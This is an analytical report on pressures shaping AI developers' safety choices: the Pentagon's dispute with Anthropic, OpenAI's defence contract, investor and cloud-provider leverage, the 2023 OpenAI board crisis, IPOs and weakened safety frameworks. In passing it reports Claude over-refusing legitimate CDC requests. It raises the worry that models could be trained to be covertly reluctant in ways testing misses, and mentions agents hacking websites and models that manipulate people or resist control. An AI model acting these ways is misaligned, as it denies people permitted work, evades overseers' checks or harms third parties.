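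Military users worked under looser rules than the public and were allowed, for example, to use Claude in offensive cyber operations. Two uses stayed off limits: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

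In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email for three months. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

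Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

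Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The formal designation reached Anthropic the same day.

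### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the country fights, because they are accountable for it and a software supplier is not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. On this view, the restrictions were unnecessary, and accepting them would have let a company decide where the law's limits lay.

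Officials also doubted that the restrictions would work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander under attack would have good reason to dislike this.

Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable its software during an operation it disliked. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive mission. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

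Government lawyers also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody alleged malice, but the episode showed that safeguards designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seemed to, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

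The evidence gave little support to the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its lawyers argued instead that the government could no longer trust the company.

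The Pentagon will want newer models, and a more serious worry is that their developer could train them to be reluctant to do certain military work in ways that testing misses. But OpenAI, Google and xAI could do the same.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
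| Law | A 2010 military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
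| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes each new version of its model through training, and he thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, because the law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", and thought openly enforcing a contract did not qualify.

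The disagreement in the last row of the table is about facts. Lin noted that Anthropic had held the same two restrictions for years without anyone in government calling it a risk, and that Hegseth raised the designation only after the argument became public. That is persuasive evidence that publicity affected the punishment. But a private refusal might still have had consequences, because Hegseth was by then insisting on the new term in every AI contract.

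Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. The Pentagon was already close to finishing part of the removal, a fast-tracked move to other models that Vincent (2026) describes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lin's ruling ended Hegseth's much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

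Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

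Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its restricted model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Officials could do without Claude when other developers offered something similar, but in April few had a model that could match Mythos at finding security flaws.

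### The effect on other customers

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them afraid of being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In public, Amodei (2026) was calmer, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. The two statements are compatible, since the larger estimate assumed that Hegseth's wider ban would stand. Still, a company has reason to stress the harm to a judge and play it down to customers.

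The loss was probably smaller than the estimate. Lin's March order blocked the measures within a month, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. Nobody outside the company can tell how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of new uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Henderson raised the same concern, writing that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That gives other developers a reason to agree early and in private, before outsiders know that any demand was made.

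### OpenAI's agreement and the users who left

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) said the company shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but would run them only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic did not have technical controls of this kind over Claude in military systems. Many users still thought OpenAI was taking Anthropic's contract by agreeing to terms Anthropic had refused.

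Some of them seem to have acted on it. Claude overtook ChatGPT on 28 February to become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to a news story on Lightsource. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often that day as the day before.

Neither figure counts cancelled subscriptions. Apple's chart reflects recent downloads, so the top app can have far fewer users than the one below it, and some people who installed Claude surely kept ChatGPT. The uninstall rate is normally low. If one user in 1,000 deleted the app on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so on 28 February.

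The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. That figure included people who had shared a message or signed up on the campaign's website, as well as those who had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI had reported more than 50 million paying subscribers in late February, so it would have lost about 3% of them even if all 1.5 million had been subscribers who left for good. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many actually cancelled.

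OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the contract anyway. On 2 March Altman said that they were adding language about surveillance, and admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording bars domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. Buying data can let agencies avoid asking a judge for a warrant. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

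OpenAI's amendment to its Defense Department deal is a real concession on mass surveillance, but it leaves room to argue about data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* quotes a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for such surveillance. The new terms had also not been formally signed when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described them on 3 March. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week had raised further doubts about how far the company would go for the government.

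Users probably deserve some of the credit, since OpenAI acted only two days after they began to leave. But journalists and AI researchers were also criticising the deal, and OpenAI had to consider its own employees. Some of them joined Google employees in filing a court brief supporting Anthropic later that month.

In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that records from a lawsuit showed the military seeking "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it signed, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). If so, the records show what the military asked for but not what it got. Most users who object to a contract will never see it. These records came out only because The Intercept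 sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

### Polls and elections

Americans are wary of AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Both surveys predate the Pentagon dispute, and they are poor guides to what people will buy, since ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users while public concern was high.

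Voters, unlike customers, can change the rules for every developer at once. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the issues. Military contracts were not prominent. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few races beyond some local ones. It also judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and that strong legislation had become much more likely.

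A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would settle part of the February dispute. "All lawful uses" would no longer include such surveillance, and no rival could win a contract by agreeing to allow it. The law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" for insisting on the same limit.

Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety may bring political backlash, which had already happened by then. According to Lin, the public stand that sent Claude to the top of the app chart was also a large part of what provoked the government. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should keep its restrictions but stop talking about them, and users couldn't reward the company for restrictions they didn't know about.

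### When does distrust make developers safer?

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) studies this question with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people copy whatever is working for others. In the model, users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, creators decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for effective regulation.

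A user who adopts an AI system gets a benefit *b* if it is safe and *εb* if it is unsafe, where *ε* is less than 1 and is negative if the unsafe system does more harm than good. A user who doesn't adopt gets nothing. If a share *p* of systems is safe and users can't tell which, adopting benefits them on average only when *p* + (1 − *p*)*ε* is above zero. When an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (*ε* = −1), this requires more than half of systems to be safe.

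General distrust alone does not make creators safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adoption earns a creator 10 and safety costs 3. If users adopt, a safe creator earns 7 and an unsafe one 10. If users stay away, the safe creator loses 3 and the unsafe one breaks even. The unsafe creator is better off by 3 in both cases, so general distrust lowers creators' earnings but gives them no incentive to be safe.

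Now suppose an effective regulator fines unsafe creators 5. When users adopt, an unsafe creator earns 5 and a safe one earns 7, so creators do better by being safe. But regulators have incentives too. Suppose a regulator gains 4 when users adopt and loses 2 by regulating effectively. If users adopt whether or not regulation is effective, a lax regulator gets 4 and an effective one gets only 2, so lax regulation spreads. If users adopt only where regulation is effective, a lax regulator gets nothing and an effective one still gets 2.

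Distrust makes creators safer when users can tell good regulators from bad ones and respond to the difference. The penalty must also exceed the cost of safety, and regulators must gain more from adoption than they spend on regulating. Alalawi and colleagues also consider having governments reward good regulators directly, which produces some trustworthy development if the technology isn't too risky for users.

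The model's regulator wants the public to trust AI, but in the Pentagon dispute the government was a buyer trying to remove a safeguard. Users who waited for an effective regulator to reassure them would have been relying on a party to the dispute, so they would have had to judge the developers themselves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models that situation as a repeated game in which trusting a developer means checking on it less often. In that game, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users when checking is difficult, and checking OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon took a lawsuit.

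### When users can outweigh a powerful customer

In February, users were unusually well placed to judge the issue and act on it. It was easy to explain because most people understand what it means for the government to spy on them. They could install Claude on their phones for free in about a minute, and its maker, Anthropic, had just lost government business over the same issue. Even so, users got one company's contract changed but did not change the Pentagon's policy.

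The pressure weakens if any of these advantages is missing. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" needs explaining, and a lower refusal rate can be harmless if the refusals were mistaken. Someone who objected to all military use of AI had no obvious alternative among the leading American developers, since Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract and wanted to keep it. A business that has built its software on ChatGPT cannot leave quickly, and neither can a person attached to a particular model, though for different reasons.

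A company's sources of revenue also matter. The Pentagon contract was worth much less to OpenAI than its individual subscriptions, so a boycott threatened its larger source of revenue. Anthropic gained public goodwill, but some of its business customers also work for the military. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $2 billion a year in sales, it would have needed more than eight million new $20-a-month subscribers to replace that revenue, and most people who downloaded Claude that weekend were using it for free.

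## How much influence do investors and cloud providers have?

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the price Anthropic set in November, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion. Unlike ordinary shares, these shares carry no votes. But Amazon and Google also rent computers to Anthropic, sell its models and compete with it.

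### Several roles at once

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". OpenAI has had a similar relationship with Microsoft since 2019. In February 2026 it formed another with Amazon, which agreed to invest up to $50 billion.

| Partner and developer | Stake | Sells it computing capacity | Resells its models | Rival models |
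|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, no vote | Yes, partly on Amazon's own chips | Yes | Nova |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4%, no vote | Yes, partly on Google's own chips | Yes | Gemini |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Smaller | Yes | Yes | MAI |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, diluted since | Yes | Yes | MAI |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion promised | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Nova |

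A cloud provider can make a developer wait for computing capacity. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its cloud providers may first serve their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Anthropic was already paying a high price for extra capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so even a short delay in getting new machines would have hurt the company.

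Anthropic says the cloud partners that resell its models have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which would help Google price Gemini just below Claude. The partners also keep a fee on each sale, which matters more now that cloud marketplaces supply nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. In 2023 they supplied 11%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

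Investors can also pay in instalments and attach conditions to each one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. If delaying a model made Anthropic miss one of Google's targets, it could lose funding as well as sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how likely that is. The threat is also less serious now than when the companies signed the contract, because Anthropic has since raised so much money elsewhere.

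Amazon and Google would hurt themselves by using this leverage crudely. Between January and September 2026, Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its private investments, mostly from its Anthropic shares. Each company also expects more than $100 billion in payments for computing. According to resource dependence theory, such mutual dependence cancels much of each side's power over the other. A threat to switch off Anthropic's computers would therefore not be believable. A cloud provider would more plausibly give Anthropic lower priority for chips, or show its own model first in its online store.

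There seems to be no public record of a cloud provider using its position to change a safety decision. Regulators have worried mainly about competition. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in a staff report (FTC, 2025) that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could make it more expensive for developers to switch providers and could give the providers sensitive technical and business information.

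### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board once had nearly complete legal authority over the company. It governed a charity that controlled the business, and investors could not vote for directors. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take him back.

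Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Investors spent the weekend lobbying for his return. When that failed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. That Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men there unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for everyone.

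Microsoft's job offer made the OpenAI employees' threat to quit believable. Without it, an employee who quit in protest would have given up a salary and perhaps very valuable shares. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, a position Nadella described to the interviewer Kara Swisher by saying, "We are below them, above them, around them." It could also pay the employees, so they could have carried on with similar work there.

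Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many signatories surely also admired Altman or feared for their projects, and some probably felt pressure to sign because their colleagues had. We can't tell from the letter how much each motive mattered.

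OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay and work for his successor. If most of the employees had left for Microsoft, the directors would have kept full control of a company with almost no staff. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

On another reading, the board was more to blame because it never properly explained itself. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that, at the other directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Employees and investors saw none of it and got only one vague sentence of explanation. Even Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, reportedly threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence for their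 decision.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm found that the previous directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the loss of trust and the safety concerns are harder to separate than the review suggests.

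The evidence is consistent with the board being vulnerable to a staff exodus and then giving staff no reason to stay. Nobody can know whether publishing the memo would have kept enough of them. The case is also only weak evidence that investors will override a decision to delay a dangerous model, because the board had not made such a decision.

### Money with conditions

Investors had a more lasting effect on OpenAI through the terms of their funding. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. Later investors had lower limits.

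New investors wanted the cap removed. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert to a more ordinary company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its governance by the end of the year.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have left the charity with shares but no control. Former employees and civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns, as investors had required in exchange for their money. Public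 officials preserved the charity's formal control through its right to appoint the new company's directors, and the charity received about 26% of the company.

Microsoft also had to agree, which gave it a chance to renegotiate its own rights. Under the old contract, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. The board could so have kept the most powerful models from OpenAI's largest investor. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel to confirm any such declaration and extended Microsoft's rights to models and products, including those built after AGI, until 2032.

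In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's new computing capacity, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the companies loosened the arrangement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Adding Amazon as an investor and supplier has made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but OpenAI now has two major suppliers that are also investors.

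### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares offered, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The banks could buy another 147 million and evidently did, since *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026) puts the total sold at 1.127 billion. Anthropic would have raised about $91.6 billion before fees. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that seven business partners, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares.

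Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed at $82.79 on 25 November and were back at $111.78 on 2 December. Only about 8.6% of the company's shares came to market in the offering, so a modest number of buyers or sellers can move the price a long way.

A listed company must publish results every quarter. A safety delay can reduce sales in the next set of results, but the accidents it prevents never appear in the accounts. Shareholders cannot easily remove Anthropic's managers, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote. The managers still have reason to care about the share price, because a low price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

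The share price affects staff more directly. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The first broader release, on 15 December, is due to let insiders sell up to 303 million shares that they had agreed to hold. An engineer who thinks a launch should wait may now be able to look up how much money a delay would cost them. Selling shares also reduces this pressure, because staff who have already sold can better afford to object or resign.

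Disclosure to investors also informs outsiders. Anthropic made its customer concentration, compute contracts and estimate of rule-breaking customers public largely because it wanted to sell shares. OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus confidentially and has published nothing comparable.

But a prospectus also has to sell the company. Anthropic listed human extinction among its risks, yet Mowshowitz thinks it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so that it would sound as much like a normal company as possible.

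Shareholder lawsuits can encourage or discourage caution. Investors may sue if a company misleads them, so a developer takes a legal risk if it exaggerates its safeguards or hides a costly delay. They can also sue directors for neglecting safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee the aircraft's safety. The suit came only after the deaths, and insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in 2021, which must have weakened the deterrent.

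### Why OpenAI did not list in 2026

Altman told Fortune on 11 September 2026 that, with so much going on in AI safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked about timing, he said, "I would say not 2026." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was happy to delay the listing to do what safety required. A Reuters story in the Taipei Times, *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026), gives the same reason. Altman spoke after groups of AI agents had hacked websites and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned that week.

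Safety was probably not the only reason, because OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay before those events. When it announced its confidential filing in June, it said a listing might "be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was inclined to wait until 2027. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then fallen quickly, and markets were unsettled. Altman's explanation may well be sincere, but it also let OpenAI postpone a sale that had started to look less attractive.

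He also argued more broadly that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Staying private helps with that because there is no daily share price to reflect investors' displeasure. Private investors can still set conditions, as SoftBank did. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI, $35 billion depended on conditions that reportedly included a stock-market listing or the achievement of AGI. If that report is right, delaying a listing could also delay that money, unless OpenAI achieves AGI first.

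### Does capital always push for speed?

The jump in Anthropic's shares after it announced its six-week delay was part of a 35% rise between 25 November and 2 December. Other news and the small number of shares on sale could explain much of that rise, so the jump doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

Slower AI development can suit investors. *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), an essay on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that Amodei called for slower AI progress in September, just as Anthropic's growth was falling short of forecasts. Its annualised revenue had reached about $65 billion in July, below the $70 billion to $80 billion that outside trackers expected. Talk of deliberate pacing gave shareholders a better explanation for the shortfall than weak demand. The essay also compares an industry-wide slowdown to a cartel's production quota, which would let every developer spend less while the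 leader kept its lead. It concludes that Amodei's fear is probably real, but that the timing of his call was convenient.

That argument works best for a slowdown that competitors share. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later it slowed down for six weeks. It could afford to because its cash at the end of September and the money from the share sales came to roughly $250 billion.

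Investors who are also competitors have mixed interests. If a delayed model release cut Anthropic's market value by $10 billion, Google's stake would lose about $1.3 billion, but Google might gain some of Anthropic's disappointed customers for Gemini. Anthropic would also still owe Google for computing capacity. Google could therefore be fairly relaxed about the delay, for reasons unrelated to safety.

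Ordinary shareholders have good reason to fear an accident that would destroy the company, and regulators are already interested. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded the testimony on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they give the largest disasters less weight than they should.

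Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model three months early would earn a company $5 billion. If the early release carries a 2% chance of an accident that costs the company $500 billion, the expected loss is $10 billion and shareholders should prefer to wait. Now suppose the chance is only 0.2%, but the accident would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to everyone is $20 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $3 billion and they do better by releasing early.

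A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would bear more of that $10 trillion, so it has more reason to want caution. Such funds can buy Anthropic's ordinary shares, but the founders can outvote them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raises the opposite possibility, that some investors will pay less for the shares because Anthropic must weigh humanity's interests against theirs.

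## Has commercial pressure weakened safety commitments?

To blame commercial pressure for weakening a safety commitment, one would want evidence that the company made the commitment before the pressure arose, later weakened it, and had a commercial reason for doing so, which either the company gave or documents reveal. One would also have to weigh other explanations, such as new evidence that the original commitment did little good.

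Large customers objected to Anthropic's data retention rule and some of them won an exemption, which comes close to passing this test. But the rule was only 12 weeks old, and Anthropic had expected the objections from the start. The promises in the companies' safety frameworks are older and cover much more.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures to keep the risk acceptable (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready or pause.

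The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February without that promise, though Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations for every developer on its own. Those recommendations now include protecting model weights from thieves who work for a government.

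Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had made it hard to keep. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) cites a Time interview in which Jared Kaplan said that commitments by one company no longer made sense given the competition.

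The company had other reasons too. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the research organisation RAND considered the highest level of security on its scale currently impossible. By contrast, the safeguards that Anthropic had already adopted came "at reasonable costs".

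The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version went further by replacing the strict default with looser safeguards, which Anthropic will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

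Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to accept it. They think an honest policy is better than a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken, and they point out that a company that must pause when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it. This is a good defence of Anthropic's candour, but it implies that competition had made the promise hard to believe.

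This is the best-documented case of a company weakening its framework under pressure. Anthropic made the commitment when it had little revenue, weakened it when its run rate was about $14 billion, and gave competition as the reason. That may not count as a commercial reason, because Anthropic said it feared losing influence over safety rather than losing sales. But its influence depends heavily on its sales, so the two fears are hard to separate.

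Pete Hegseth's ultimatum to Dario Amodei about military use probably doesn't explain the rewrite, although the new policy is dated the same day. The policy had never covered the two uses in dispute, and a complete rewrite must have taken much longer than the final days of that argument.

Anthropic still promises, in an appendix to the July version of its policy, to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The leading companies are so close in capability that this promise may never apply. In April the company also clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, as it did in November.

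Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. It narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the original standard before the launch, but no public document shows that the launch date influenced the decision. Anthropic said that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway.

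### The clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to stay more protective than the other developer.

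OpenAI reasoned that withholding a dangerous ability achieves little if people can get it elsewhere. This holds for a criminal who already has one unguarded model and would gain little from another, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and some of them would never look for the rival's product. There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using the clause. OpenAI therefore weakened the text of an earlier commitment for a competitive reason, but there is no known change in what it released.

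Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In May 2024 the company wrote that if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It added that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other organisations did, since those measures would do society little good if only one company applied them.

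In September 2025 Google DeepMind made its safety framework stricter by adding rules about models that manipulate people or resist human control, and by extending its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff use. Google's commitments have therefore not steadily weakened. The company also gave no commercial reason for the weaker wording about a hold.

All three companies now make some safeguards depend on what their rivals do. They may have responded separately to the same competition, or copied one another. Williams and Freund worry about copying, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could cite Anthropic's 2026 version as an excuse to weaken their own.

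### Shorter tests and late reports

Companies can also leave a commitment's wording unchanged but put less work into meeting it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models for serious risks. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient.

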